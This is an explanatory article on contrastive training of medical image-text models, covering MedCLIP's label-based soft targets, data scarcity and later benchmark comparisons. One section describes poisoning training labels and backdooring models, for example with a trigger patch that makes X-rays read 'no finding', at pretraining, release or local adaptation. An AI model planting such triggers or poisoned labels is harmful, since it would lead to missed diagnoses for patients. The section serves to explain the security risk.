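# Weakly paired supervision in medical vision-language models and its security risks

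## Why medical image-text models train without matched reports

A medical vision-language model represents medical images and text in a shared numerical space, so that software can compare an X-ray with a sentence such as "there is fluid around the lungs". Developers train these models on images and text together, and the most obvious text to use is the radiologist's report on each examination. Matching each image only with its own report is called strict pairing. But public collections of images with their own reports are small, and for some kinds of imaging they barely exist. Some developers therefore use weakly paired supervision, which matches an image with text that was not written about it, either because both carry the same disease label or because a program infers that the text fits. A disease label records whether a finding, such as edema (a build-up of fluid), is present, absent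 or uncertain.

Weak pairing makes far more data usable for training, but the trained model then depends on the accuracy of the labels. One wrong label, whether accidental or planted by an attacker, can match an image with many unsuitable texts.

### Encoders, embeddings and the standard loss

Many of these models follow a design called ConVIRT, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*. Its image encoder is a neural network that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and its text encoder is another that does the same for a sentence drawn at random from the report. A small extra network behind each encoder converts its list into an embedding, a list whose length is the same for images and text. The usual measure of how well two embeddings agree is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between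 them when each is treated as an arrow. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Before training, these similarities mean nothing. Contrastive learning gives them a meaning by pulling the embeddings of matching images and texts together and pushing the others apart. At each step the computer draws a batch of N image-report pairs and works out all N × N similarities, of which only N belong to true pairs. For the image with embedding v_i and its own text with embedding u_i, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

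$$\ell_i^{\,v\to u} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i, u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences between similarities. The fraction behaves like the probability that a classifier gives to the right text among N candidates. For example, in a batch of two with a temperature of 0.07, if an image has similarity 0.5 with its own report and 0.4 with the other patient's, the fraction is about 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If training lowers the similarity with the other patient's report to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01.

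A second loss does the same in the opposite direction, starting from each text and comparing it with all N images. Call the batch average of the first loss A and that of the second B. Training minimises a weighted average of the two, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{total loss} = \lambda A + (1-\lambda) B$$

Both formulas count every text in the batch except the image's own as a wrong answer, whatever those other texts mean.

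### Classifying images without labelled examples

The method became famous outside medicine. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a simplified version of ConVIRT trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. CLIP's main attraction was zero-shot classification, which assigns an image to a class without training on labelled examples of the task. The user writes a short text for each class, for instance by filling in the template "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each text into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the image, and CLIP chooses the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test of everyday object recognition, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching an older network trained on 1.28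 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

Medical images need a small change to the procedure because one scan can show several findings. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er et al., 2024) applies the method to chest CT. For each abnormality, it compares the scan with two texts, one stating that the abnormality is present and the other that it is not.

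CLIP itself is of little use on X-rays. In *MedCLIP*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested it on chest images that each showed one of five conditions. It classified 20.16% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. A model trained on web photographs evidently needs training on medical images and text before it can do zero-shot diagnosis.

### Why public pairs were scarce

In 2022, medical models had far less paired data available than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Wang and colleagues counted 377,111 images with 201,063 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray database from a Boston hospital. CLIP had about 2,000 pairs for each of those reports. They also counted 223,415 images in CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford that had disease labels but no public reports.

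Radiologists write reports as part of their routine work, and Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting text as abundant in a typical hospital's computer systems. But reports are hard to share outside the hospital because they contain names, dates and record numbers, which take a great deal of work to remove reliably.

De-identifying the CheXpert reports for Stanford's later release took a year and 25 to 30 human annotators, according to *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024). A program first found the identifying passages and replaced them with invented ones of the same kind, so that any real name left behind would not stand out. Annotators then read every report for passages the program had missed, and a radiologist reviewed the list of replacements. The reports held 853,878 identifying passages, most of them dates. The program had overlooked 23 completely and 841 in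 part, so much of the human labour went into confirming that it had worked. The licence still allows only research use and forbids redistribution.

Expert time is the other large expense. Specialists can describe or label images from scratch, but few projects can pay for that at scale. Chambon and colleagues checked their automatic labels against 500 reports that eight board-certified radiologists had labelled, but a set of that size is far too small to train on.

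Publishing labels without the reports avoids both problems. A label extractor, which is a program or language model that reads a report and outputs disease labels, can run inside the hospital. The hospital then publishes the images with their labels, which contain no names or dates. CheXpert provides labels for 14 observations in this way, and many other collections also offer labels without text. Chambon and colleagues compare their own collection with ten existing chest X-ray collections and list only three of the ten as including reports: MIMIC-CXR, the much smaller OpenI, and PadChest, whose reports are in Spanish.

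Training only on matched image-report pairs excludes labelled images that lack a report. Wang and colleagues' MedCLIP can use these images because it matches images and sentences by the findings they share.

### Patients with the same disease

Wang and colleagues argued for weak pairing both because matched data was scarce and because strict pairing produces false negatives, which are texts that the loss treats as mismatches although they fit the image. Suppose two patients in a batch both have fluid around the lungs and nothing else of note. Either report would fit either image, but the standard loss counts each patient's report as wrong for the other's image, and training pushes that image and report apart.

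The formula makes the problem worse because training pushes each wrong text away from an image in proportion to that text's share of the sum in the denominator. The texts closest to the image are pushed hardest, and a report of the same disease will usually be among them. If the two reports are word for word the same, their embeddings are the same too, and in a batch of two the fraction can never exceed one half. If the wording differs a little, training can still reduce the loss, but only by using whatever distinguishes the two patients' reports, which may be something useful, like the side of the chest or the amount of fluid, or may equally be one radiologist's phrasing.

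A rough calculation shows how often this could happen. In the CheXpert Plus labels, 38.6% of images are positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 10% are labeled "no finding". MedCLIP was trained in batches of 100. In a random batch of that size, an image with an effusion would appear alongside about 38 others with one. Many of those patients have further findings, so their reports are only partly interchangeable. An image with no finding would appear alongside about ten others like it, and reports of normal chests differ in little except wording. CLIP's web data had much less of this problem because Radford and colleagues gathered it with 500,000 search queries and capped the number of pairs from each.

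The same problem arises beyond chest X-rays. In *Ultrasound-CLIP*, Jin, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that a strict division into right and wrong texts is hard to defend for ultrasound, because different phrases describe similar findings. They instead grade how closely two descriptions agree. In *Learning to Read Where to Look*, Ging, Arnold and colleagues (2026) mention the problem for CT. Part of their model learns to find the slice of a scan that a sentence describes. They take the wrong answers for that task from other slices of the same scan, so that a slice from another patient with the same disease is not counted as wrong.

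### The supply of reports in 2026

Chest X-rays have gained the most matched reports since 2022. CheXpert Plus added 187,711, and *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) released another 160,000 studies with reports, from 109,487 patients at 79 sites in the United States. The earlier large collections each came from a single institution, but a chest X-ray model no longer has to rely on one hospital's reports. Including the 227,835 studies in MIMIC-CXR, researchers can now obtain about 575,000 chest X-ray reports in English, though CLIP had 700 times as many image-text pairs in 2021.

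When Hamamci and colleagues introduced CT-RATE, a public set of 25,692 chest CT scans with reports from one centre, they wrote that the largest existing 3D collections held a few thousand cases and no text. The owners of one earlier chest CT collection had published only a small part of it, without the reports. Larger sets now exist, but not all are public. Ging and colleagues trained on 97,760 pairs of scans and reports from 50,474 patients, collected at a single hospital over 13 years. They promise to publish their code and trained models but describe the dataset as internal. *TotalFM* (2026) describes a model that learned to match images and text from 140,000 CT series. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, point out that hospitals cannot freely pool clinical data, so the growth of these archives does little for researchers outside the hospitals that hold them.

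Scientific articles are another source. Lozano, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *BIOMEDICA*, extracted 24 million figures with captions from 6 million open-access papers. Only 17% of the figures, or about 4 million, are microscopy or clinical images, while 57% are plots and charts. A caption is also written to explain a figure to an article's readers, whereas a radiologist's report goes through what an examination did and did not find.

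Other kinds of imaging remain badly served:

- **Ultrasound.** Jin and colleagues found that it made up between 0.01% and about 5% of five major medical image-text collections, although it is the second most widely used form of medical imaging. Their own set has 364,365 pairs, but these come from 11,676 cases on teaching sites and in other public repositories, with video clips cut into a frame every half second. That is about 31 images per case, and the texts are mostly captions of 25 words or fewer. Full clinical reports do exist in hospitals: *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding* (2026) draws on examinations with detailed reports that several large institutions collected between 2014 and 2025.
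- **Mammography.** The public VinDr-Mammo set contains 20,000 images from 5,000 patients, with labels and no reports. *MammoWise* (2026) pairs it with DMID, which does have reports, for 510 images. The team behind *Cross-Modal Clinical Knowledge Integration for Mammography Report Generation* (2026) cited the lack of public reports as its reason for assembling about 19,000 pairs from three Chinese hospitals.
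- **Brain MRI.** *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) uses seven public datasets for X-ray, CT and other imaging, but its 24,770 brain MRI pairs are in-house. One project's choice does not prove that no public equivalent exists, though it does suggest that a good one is hard to find.

*Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets and found that most were small and narrow in scope, with 3D scans and video much scarcer than 2D images. As of 2026, data scarcity is a weaker argument for weak pairing in chest X-rays than it was in 2022, but it is still a strong one for ultrasound and mammography.

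Disease labels would probably still be useful even if reports were plentiful. Ging and colleagues had many true pairs of scans and reports, and still added short texts such as "Pleural effusion is present", which they matched to scans by label. With true pairs alone, the model put the right scan among its ten closest matches for 29.4% of reports, but it scored only 56.9 for recognising diseases, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With label texts alone, disease recognition rose to 84.8, but the retrieval figure fell to 5.6%. The full model, which used both, reached 83.8 and 31.5%. CT-CLIP, which Hamamci and colleagues trained on true pairs, scores 73.1 on the same disease test, so the size of the gap in disease recognition should not be generalised. Even so, models seem to learn something from labels that they learn poorly from strict pairing with reports, which gives developers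 a reason to keep using labels where reports are available.

### How an attacker can corrupt a model

Data poisoning means inserting false or manipulated records into training data to change what a model learns. The aim may simply be to make the model worse at everything. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In an image, the trigger could be a small patch in one corner or a faint pattern across the whole picture. A model with a backdoor might classify ordinary chest X-rays as well as any other model but label every X-ray with the patch "no finding".

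Two measurements describe such an attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary images without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of images with a trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Suppose a model correctly classifies 600 of 1,000 ordinary test images, but assigns 950 of them to the chosen class after someone adds the trigger. Its clean accuracy is 60% and the attack success rate is 95%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because a drop in clean accuracy might lead a hospital to investigate or reject the model.

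The success rate needs a baseline because a model that ignored the trigger and guessed among five equally common classes would still put a fifth of the images in the attacker's class. A careful evaluation therefore leaves out images that belong to that class, or reports how often the model chose it without the trigger.

Corruption can happen at three stages in a model's life, and the attacker's powers differ at each.

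**Pretraining** is the long first round of training on a large general collection. An attacker at this stage typically controls some of the records but not how the developer trains the model. Modern collections offer many places to interfere. For example, Jin and colleagues took cases from five public repositories and used a commercial language model to extract the diagnostic labels, then medical annotators and senior doctors reviewed the results. A false entry could come from a repository or from the extraction step. Under weak pairing, the attacker may not need to write a false report, because a false label is enough to change which texts an image matches.

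**Release** is when developers make a finished model available to users. Lozano and colleagues host their models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, and Chambon and colleagues published several trained models along with the CheXpert reports. Open release lets a hospital avoid the cost of pretraining, but it also lets anyone download a clean model, train a backdoor into it and offer the altered copy to others. This attacker has the entire model and does not need the original training data.

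**Local adaptation** means adjusting a downloaded model to a hospital's own scanners, patients and reporting habits. Hospitals do this because it can improve performance. Li and colleagues, for example, raised their model's disease-recognition score at one institution from 70.5 to 82.1 by retraining it on local data. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Lin, Xu and Qin, 2025) describes two main methods. Fine-tuning changes some or all of the model's internal values. Prompt learning leaves those values unchanged and trains only a few numerical tokens that are added to the text input, which takes less computation and works with little data. An attacker at this stage needs influence over the local training images or over whoever carries out the adaptation. The original model can be sound, so checking it before adaptation would not reveal the attack.

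## MedCLIP: matching images and text that share a disease label

Under weak pairing, a false label can be enough to corrupt a model, so how a model turns labels into matches affects its security as well as its accuracy. MedCLIP, designed by Wang and colleagues, separates the images from their reports, gives each image and each sentence a list of findings, and trains the model to rate an image and a sentence as more similar the more their lists agree. The resulting model is fairly good at naming diseases on a chest X-ray, but in later tests it was barely better than chance at picking out the report that belongs to a given X-ray.

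### From reports to lists of findings

MedCLIP's training text came from MIMIC-CXR. Wang and colleagues took the two sections of each report that describe and interpret the image, split them into sentences, and dropped sentences of fewer than three words. They then ran MetaMap, a program that finds medical terms in ordinary text and maps different wordings to one entry in a standard vocabulary. They kept 14 types of entry:

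- no finding
- enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it)
- cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart)
- lung opacity
- lung lesion
- edema
- consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air)
- pneumonia
- atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung)
- pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall)
- pleural effusion
- other pleural abnormality
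- fracture
- support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers

CheXpert's images already had labels, and MetaMap translated the label names into the same vocabulary, so that "Normal" became "no finding". *CXR-CLIP* (You, Gu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rule-based program had extracted these labels from the impression section of each report. MedCLIP's matching therefore depends on programs to extract labels from text for both the images and the text it matches.

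Each image and each sentence gets a vector of 14 numbers, with a 1 for every finding on its list and a 0 everywhere else.

### From lists to training targets

Call the image's vector l_img and the sentence's vector l_txt. Their similarity s is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$s = \frac{l_{img}\cdot l_{txt}}{\lVert l_{img}\rVert\,\lVert l_{txt}\rVert}$$

Because the entries are ones and zeros, the top of the fraction is the number of findings the two lists share. The bottom is the square root of the product of the two lists' finding counts. The result ranges from 0 for lists with no findings in common to 1 for identical lists.

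At each training step the computer draws N images and, separately, N sentences. Wang and colleagues used N = 100. The sentences need not include any from the image's own report. A function called softmax then turns the similarities between image i and all the sentences into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$y_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

These shares are soft targets, which are graded values for how strongly the image should match each text. The model's predicted share for sentence j, ŷ_ij, is the fraction from the standard loss with that sentence's similarity in the numerator.

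The temperature τ in that fraction starts at 0.07 and changes during training. The semantic matching loss measures how far the predictions are from the targets:

$$L^{v\to t} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_{ij}\log \hat{y}_{ij}$$

As in ConVIRT, a second loss works in the opposite direction, and MedCLIP's training minimises the unweighted average of the two. The standard loss of ConVIRT and CLIP is the special case where the target is 1 for the image's own text and 0 for every other text.

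As an example, take an image labelled with pleural effusion and edema, in a batch with three texts:

| Findings in the text | Similarity s | exp(s) | Soft target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.353 |
| Pleural effusion and edema | 1 | 2.718 | 0.473 |
| Pneumothorax | 0 | 1 | 0.174 |

The text with both findings gets the largest target, and the text with one gets much of the rest. Strict pairing would have treated at least two of these three texts as entirely wrong matches.

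Suppose the image's embedding has a similarity of 0.50 with each of the first two texts and 0.40 with the third. At a temperature of 0.07, the predicted shares are 0.447, 0.447 and 0.107. Training lowers each share above its target and raises each share below its target. It therefore moves the image away from the effusion text and slightly towards the text with both findings, which is desirable. But it also moves the image towards the pneumothorax text, because that text's share of 0.107 is below its target of 0.174.

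### How much weight unrelated texts get

The pneumothorax text gets a target of 0.174 although it has nothing in common with the image. This follows from the softmax. Because s lies between 0 and 1, exp(s) lies between 1 and 2.718, so a perfect match can never have more than 2.718 times the target of an unrelated text. In a full batch the unrelated texts are usually the majority, and their small shares add up. If 10 of 100 texts match the image perfectly and the other 90 share nothing with it, the matches together receive

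$$\frac{10e}{10e+90} \approx 0.23$$

or 23% of the target, and the 90 unrelated texts receive 77%. Ignoring the labels altogether and treating all 100 texts alike would have given the matches 10%.

The loss is lowest when the predicted shares equal the targets. At a temperature of 0.07, this requires the image's similarity to a perfect match to be only 0.07 higher than its similarity to an unrelated text. In the three-text example, similarities of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.43 would minimize the loss. A larger temperature requires a larger gap, and the temperature can change during training. At any temperature, matching the targets puts the texts in the right order. Zero-shot classification uses only the order, which may be why MedCLIP classified well despite such flat targets.

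The 23% figure applies to the published method, and the released model may differ. Software can depart from a paper's formulas, for instance by rescaling the similarities before the softmax. The documentation for Wang and colleagues' released package covers how to load and run the trained models, but not how the training code computed the targets.

Later methods make the targets sharper. *$\mathbb{X}$-Sample Contrastive Loss* (2024), for example, divides the target similarities by a separate temperature. In tests on everyday photographs, a temperature of 0.1 worked best, and high values made training unstable because they gave partial matches too much weight. MedCLIP's formula is equivalent to a temperature of 1. With 0.1, the targets in the three-text example would be about 0.051, 0.949 and almost zero. The best value for 14 disease labels may well differ, since the photograph tests compared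 whole captions.

Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, use a cut-off instead. They set every similarity below a threshold to zero, rescale the rest and divide by the total, because they argue that weak similarities only add noise. A threshold of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, would turn the example's targets into 0.293, 0.707 and 0. *Towards Text-Mask Consistency in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a model for outlining structures in medical images. The model uses a temperature and also reserves part of the target for the image's own text. MedCLIP does not reserve a part in this way because it does not keep track of which text belongs to which image.

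### Counting the possible pairs

Wang and colleagues present the number of usable pairs as a main advantage of their method. Suppose a developer has n images with their own texts, m labelled images without text, and h texts without images. Strict pairing can use n pairs. If any image can meet any text, the number of possible pairs is

$$(n+m)\times(n+h)$$

In the MedCLIP paper's example, two true pairs, three extra images and three extra texts yield 25 image-text combinations instead of 2. MedCLIP uses MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which together have 600,526 images. Combining these with the 201,063 reports in MIMIC-CXR gives about 121 billion combinations, even before the reports are split into sentences.

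MedCLIP's 121 billion pairs are not independent observations, because the target similarity of each pair depends entirely on its two lists of findings. In the same way, someone who measures the heights of 1,000 men and 1,000 women can make a million comparisons between a man and a woman, but has taken only 2,000 measurements. One more labelled image adds 201,063 pairs but only one picture and one list, and a mistake in that list affects every one of those pairs. The lists also repeat often, since 14 findings allow at most 16,384 different lists for 600,526 images.

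Training does not cover most of the combinations anyway. Wang and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data. If each pass shows every image once, alongside 100 sentences, each image appears with at most 1,000 sentences. That is less than half a percent of the number of reports, and there are more sentences than reports.

The more meaningful gain is the CheXpert images themselves, which increase the number of training images by 59%.

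### What the 2022 tests found

Training MedCLIP took eight hours on a single consumer graphics card. Wang and colleagues started with an image encoder already trained on ImageNet and a text encoder already trained on clinical notes. They compared MedCLIP with ConVIRT and with GLoRIA, a 2021 model from Huang and colleagues that also matches individual words with regions of the image.

Two of the four test sets, CheXpert-5x200 and MIMIC-5x200, contain 200 images for each of five diseases. The task in the COVID set is to decide whether a patient has COVID-19, and the task in the RSNA set is to decide whether a patient has pneumonia. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent and leaves out the variants that combine several descriptions of each class.

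| Model | CheXpert-5x200 | MIMIC-5x200 | COVID | RSNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 20 | about 50 | about 50 |
| ConVIRT | 41.9 | 40.2 | 51.8 | 47.3 |
| GLoRIA | 43.3 | 33.1 | 70.9 | 58.1 |
| MedCLIP with ResNet-50 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 84.7 | 74.2 |
| MedCLIP with Swin Transformer | 59.4 | 50.1 | 80.1 | 74.5 |

MedCLIP can use either ResNet-50 or the newer Swin Transformer as its image encoder. It was well ahead of ConVIRT even when both used ResNet-50, so the Swin design does not explain the lead.

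The labels may explain much of MedCLIP's advantage. Its training used labels for the same five diseases that appear in the first two test sets, while ConVIRT and GLoRIA learned from reports alone. Calling the test zero-shot is defensible because MedCLIP had no separate training for the five-way classification, but its training targeted those diseases far more directly than the other models' training did.

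Wang and colleagues also froze each image encoder and trained a simple classifier on top of it with labelled examples. MedCLIP's lead over GLoRIA shrank from 16 percentage points to 1 on RSNA and from 9 to 3 on COVID, but stayed at about 20 on MIMIC-5x200. On RSNA and COVID, then, GLoRIA's encoder had captured nearly as much about the disease as MedCLIP's, and MedCLIP was mainly better at matching images with written descriptions.

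The COVID result attracted attention because the training data contained no COVID-19 images. Wang and colleagues described the disease in words, using a published account of its typical appearance as patches of hazy opacity or consolidation towards the edges and lower parts of the lungs. Opacity and consolidation are both among MedCLIP's 14 findings, so the model may have recognised those, which is still useful but doesn't require knowledge of the new disease.

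Wang and colleagues also trained MedCLIP on only 20,000 samples, about a tenth of GLoRIA's 191,000 pairs, and still beat GLoRIA on CheXpert-5x200 by about one percentage point. Accuracy kept rising as they added data and had not levelled off at the full set. The win over GLoRIA with so little data was the paper's most striking claim, but it depends heavily on GLoRIA's score of 43.3%. You and colleagues list GLoRIA at 62.4% on CheXpert-5x200, above the 59.2% they give for the full MedCLIP. GLoRIA had trained on Stanford's own reports, which would help it on Stanford's images. The two papers may have worded the class descriptions differently or used different test images, and zero-shot scores are sensitive to both. If 62.4% is the more accurate score, the 20,000-sample model was about 18 points behind GLoRIA.

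In the last comparison, the models had to find text for an image. Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 images of CheXpert-5x200 and 1,000 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, 200 for each disease, and counted a sentence as correct if it came from the image's disease class. MedCLIP's top choice was correct for 45% of images, against 47% for GLoRIA. Among the top ten choices, 50% of MedCLIP's were correct and 46% of GLoRIA's. ConVIRT scored about 20%, which is chance level. This is odd, because it classified 41.9% of the same images correctly. The test could measure only whether the disease matched, because the images and sentences came from different hospitals and no sentence had been written about any of the images.

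### Later tests with patients' own reports

You et al. ran the closest comparison. Their model, CXR-CLIP, used the same type of image encoder and the same two training collections as MedCLIP. It also used CheXpert's labels, but turned them into sentences with templates written by radiologists and paired each sentence with the image whose labels it described. For MIMIC-CXR, it kept each image paired with its own report.

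CXR-CLIP and MedCLIP were almost equally accurate at zero-shot classification on CheXpert-5x200, scoring 60.1% and 59.2%. But CXR-CLIP ranked the exact report for a MIMIC-CXR image first 19.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for MedCLIP. CXR-CLIP's other refinements do not account for this gap, because a plain CLIP that You and colleagues trained on the same data, with a ResNet-50 encoder, scored 17.3%.

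Deanda, Masupalli and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Contrastive Learning Models for Medical Image-Report Retrieval*, found the same pattern with 1,770 X-rays from 994 MIMIC-CXR studies. They measured how often the right report was among a model's top five:

| Model | Right report in top five (%) |
|---|---|
| CXR-CLIP | 48.56 |
| CXR-RePaiR | 14.76 |
| MedCLIP | 1.19 |
| CLIP without medical training | 0.57 |
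| Guessing | 0.50 |

CXR-RePaiR, a version of CLIP retrained on MIMIC-CXR's true pairs, is a cleaner example of strict pairing than CXR-CLIP, which also learned from label-based sentences. Ko and Park report a similar result for a top-five test on MIMIC-CXR, with 1.3% for MedCLIP and 35.5% for a CLIP trained on true pairs.

Deanda and colleagues attribute the low score to splitting up the image-report pairs, as You and colleagues had done before them. This makes sense because the semantic matching loss does not favour an image's own report over another report with the same findings. But lost detail alone does not explain so low a score.

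If 50 of the 994 reports had exactly the same findings as the image, a model that recognised those findings perfectly and guessed among the 50 would have the right report in its top five 10% of the time. MedCLIP did this much less often.

Ko and Park's results also show that MedCLIP often retrieved reports of the wrong disease. They compared the findings in each retrieved report with those in the true report using an F1 score, which is high only if the retrieved report includes the true findings and few false ones. MedCLIP scored 15.9 out of 100, while the CLIP trained on true pairs scored 44.8. One likely reason is that MedCLIP was trained on single sentences, whereas these tests used longer reports that mention many findings. That would also explain why MedCLIP scored respectably in Wang and colleagues' own test, which used sentences.

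Soft targets seem to cause less of a problem than separating images from their reports. Ko and Park kept each image with its report and used soft targets based on wording, disease labels and a graph of the report's contents. Their full model found the right report in its top five for 38.8% of images, compared with 35.5% for plain CLIP and 33.9% for a version of their model without the graph. Label-based text also reduces exact retrieval modestly. When You and colleagues added text based on CheXpert's labels to the MIMIC-CXR training data of a ResNet-50 model, accuracy on CheXpert-5x200 rose from 56.2% to 61.7%, but exact retrieval on MIMIC-CXR fell from 21.4% to 20.2%.

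Deanda and colleagues also tested the models on X-rays with parts covered. With a quarter of the image hidden, the part of MedCLIP's top-100 score above chance fell by 34%, compared with 27% for CXR-CLIP, so MedCLIP was no more robust on that measure. The researchers suggested that it might be more robust than the other models because its total scores fell more slowly, but most of its score was at chance level to begin with, and covering part of an image does not lower that portion.

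Exact retrieval is hard for any model, partly because no model can tell identical reports apart. Ko and Park counted 15,829 reports in MIMIC-CXR's training data that read only "No acute cardiopulmonary process". In *MedProbCLIP* (2026), the best model ranked the right report first for 21.02% of images, compared with 17.14% for CXR-CLIP. MedCLIP's result is far lower than either.

### What a disease label leaves out

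A sample text in the documentation of Wang and colleagues' package shows how much detail a label can omit. It begins "opacity left costophrenic angle is new since prior exam", then describes trapped fluid as possible and a cavity as unlikely. The costophrenic angle is the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. In MedCLIP's vocabulary, the text becomes "lung opacity", perhaps with "pleural effusion". These labels leave out the side, the exact place, the comparison with an earlier scan and the radiologist's degree of confidence.

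MedCLIP's training handles the side of the body worst. *Enhancing medical vision-language contrastive learning via inter-matching relation modelling* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "right basal effusion" and "left basal effusion", which models easily confuse because the word "effusion" dominates the match. Li, Meng and colleagues added a component that relates the words to each other, but they also adopted MedCLIP's label similarity as their training target, and it gives both phrases the same value. MedCLIP's training also flipped images left to right half the time without changing the text, so an effusion on the left could appear on the right while the sentence still read "left".

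Severity is also lost in this way, since a trace of fluid and a chest half full of it both count as pleural effusion. Losing references to change over time does less harm, because a model given one X-ray has no information about an earlier one. Ko and Park deliberately removed such references from their training reports. Diseases outside the 14 types are a more serious problem. You and colleagues object that MedCLIP cannot extend its matching to conditions its label extractor does not cover.

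### Missed negation and uncertainty

Radiologists spend much of a report ruling findings out. CheXpert's labels can mark a finding as absent or uncertain, but the vectors in MedCLIP's published method contain only ones and zeros, so a finding that the radiologist ruled out looks the same as one that the report never mentioned.

Extraction errors make this worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes assigned wrong findings or missed words that express negation or uncertainty. If the extractor misses the "no" in "there is no pneumothorax", the sentence gets the label "pneumothorax" and becomes a perfect match for every image with only that label. Training then teaches the text encoder to place a denial of the disease near images of it. Wang and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques for learning from noisy data and judge MedCLIP not yet fit for practical use.

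True pairs avoid that error, but models trained on them also struggle with negation. Ko and Park gave several models a genuine report and a copy with one true finding negated. A CLIP trained on true pairs chose the genuine report 75.4% of the time on MIMIC-CXR, where guessing would give 50%. After training on similar altered reports, it reached 97.3%, though Ko and Park suspected that it had partly learned to spot unnatural wording. When they deleted the finding instead of negating it, the model scored slightly lower with that training (71.7%) than without it (72.4%). *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) includes four example searches that combine findings or exclude one, and CXR-CLIP fails all four.

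## LGDEA and other ways to supply the missing text

MedCLIP keeps images and sentences in separate pools and uses their disease labels to score how well any image matches any sentence. Other developers faced the same shortage of reports but gave each image its own text. Some write the text from the image's label, some take it from a similar image, and some use a few known pairs to infer which reports fit the remaining images. The pairing is still weak because the text describes a disease in general or was written about another patient.

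### Sentences written from X-ray labels

CXR-CLIP (You et al.) turns labels into sentences using templates written by radiologists, choosing the wording at random. A positive label for edema can become "Findings are suggestive of pulmonary edema", and a label of "no finding" can become "both lungs are clear". CXR-CLIP also has templates for negative labels, such as one that describes the heart size as normal when cardiomegaly is absent, so unlike MedCLIP, it can learn from findings that the radiologist ruled out.

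CXR-CLIP treats only the sentences made from an image's own labels as correct matches and every other text in the batch as wrong. This brings back the false negatives that MedCLIP was designed to avoid, and templates probably make them more common. The templates have only seven positive wordings for pleural effusion, so two patients in a batch of 128 studies can easily get the same sentence.

CXR-CLIP presents its method as independent of any rule-based label extractor, and the method works with labels from any source. But the CheXpert labels used in the paper came from such an extractor. If the extractor misread a report, CXR-CLIP writes a fluent sentence that repeats the error.

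Adding labeled data can improve a model's score on one test and lower it on another. You et al. added ChestX-ray14, a collection labeled for 14 diseases, to the training data of their Swin Transformer model. Its zero-shot score for detecting pneumothorax rose from 87.9 to 91.4, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On a Vietnamese collection with 18 findings, its score fell from 82.7 to 78.9.

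The model also seems to have learned the templates' style. On CheXpert-5x200, the version trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert scored 60.1% with class descriptions from an earlier paper and 64.2% with descriptions made from its own templates. A version trained without the templates gained only 1.8 points from the same change.

### Expert descriptions of retinal disease

Photographs of the retina rarely come with text. Silva-Rodríguez, Chakor and colleagues (2023), in *A Foundation Language-Image Model of the Retina (FLAIR)*, gathered 38 public datasets with 288,307 images and 101 categories, but only three included written descriptions. For the rest, they compiled descriptions of each category from clinical literature and professional standards. For example, "no diabetic retinopathy" is described as "no relevant haemorrhages, microaneurysms or exudates". Microaneurysms are small red dots, and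 exudates are whitish or yellowish deposits. Each training step uses either one of these descriptions or a text that gives only the category's name.

FLAIR then matches each image with every text in the batch that belongs to the same category. If P(i) is the set of those texts for image i, the target for text j is

$$y_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/|P(i)| & \text{if } j \text{ is in } P(i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

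where |P(i)| is the number of texts in the set. In a batch of 100 with ten matching texts, each match gets a tenth of the target and the other 90 texts get nothing. MedCLIP's published formula gives ten perfect matches only 23% between them.

With these sharper targets, however, FLAIR treats a partial match as a mismatch. A few microaneurysms are the defining sign of mild diabetic retinopathy, but some datasets label microaneurysms as a separate category. The formula therefore treats a text about microaneurysms as wrong for an image labelled "mild diabetic retinopathy". The expert descriptions may reduce this problem, since the description of the mild disease also mentions microaneurysms.

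A description that fits a disease in general can also be wrong for a particular patient. The listed signs of moderate diabetic retinopathy include "cotton wool spots", which are pale, fluffy patches on the retina. FLAIR can match that phrase with any image in the category, including images without these patches.

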